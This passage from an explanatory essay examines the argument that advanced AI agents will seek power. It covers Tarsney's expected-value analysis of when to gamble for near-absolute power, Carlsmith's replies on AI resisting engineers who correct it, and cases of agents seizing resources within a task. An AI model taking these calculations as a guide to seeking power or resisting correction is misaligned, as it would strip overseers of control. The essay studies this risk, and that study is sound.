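Real choices rarely take this form, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of all such agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, which leaves each of the others with a chance of a sixth. The table shows the best expected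 result on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Power | Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | Agent that likes only one |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.33 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.83 | 0.5 |

We can't predict which kind of power an agent will seek without knowing how hard it is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcomes, but if it is hard to please, it wants help getting the best ones.

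The difficulty disappears if an agent can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better than that, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose an agent expects a result of 0.3 if it leaves things alone, 1 if it wins absolute power, and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. If it expected 0.95 from leaving things alone, it would need a chance above 95 per cent.

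Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to risk or give up a great deal to try for it. It may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life. The power also has to arrive in time for the prediction to apply, so an agent that cares only about this afternoon won't want a position that takes ten years to reach.

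One agent can also gain power without others losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when they want different things and won't give way.

### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of the argument for catastrophe can say that it needs less than Thorstad demands. Carlsmith's version requires only that some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways, not that most agents would. Tarsney observes that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Small chances also add up across many agents. If 100 agents each had an independent 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one did would be about 63 per cent. Copies of one model are not independent, though, so if a company ran 100 of them,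 their failures would tend to happen together.

Human restraint may also have another explanation. Carlsmith points out that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Great power is hard for people to gain because they have roughly equal abilities and face laws and rivals. A much more capable agent might gain it easily. This answers the part of Thorstad's objection that concerns the difficulty of gaining power. But most people would not take the cheque if they had to kill somebody to reach it, so the reply works only for agents whose other values are weak.

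Such values might take the form of a habit of not considering certain plans. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid for two towns and wrongly wants to supply only one of them. It might plan cleverly to do so but never consider resisting the engineers who come to correct it. Training could encourage this habit, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they observe. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible but suspects it would be hard to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking plans that would work according to its world model.

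A different reply is that agents can acquire power without long horizons or persistent goals. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight, and neither team was directly rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps in the environment, but both learned to take control of them within single games. He notes that it isn't clear how much the players were planning, and the most important objects in their environment were things like ramps. But an agent with a broad model of the real world could also find useful things to seize within a single assignment. The unassigned course of action that METR described in August 2026 took place during a test and need not have served any aim beyond that test.
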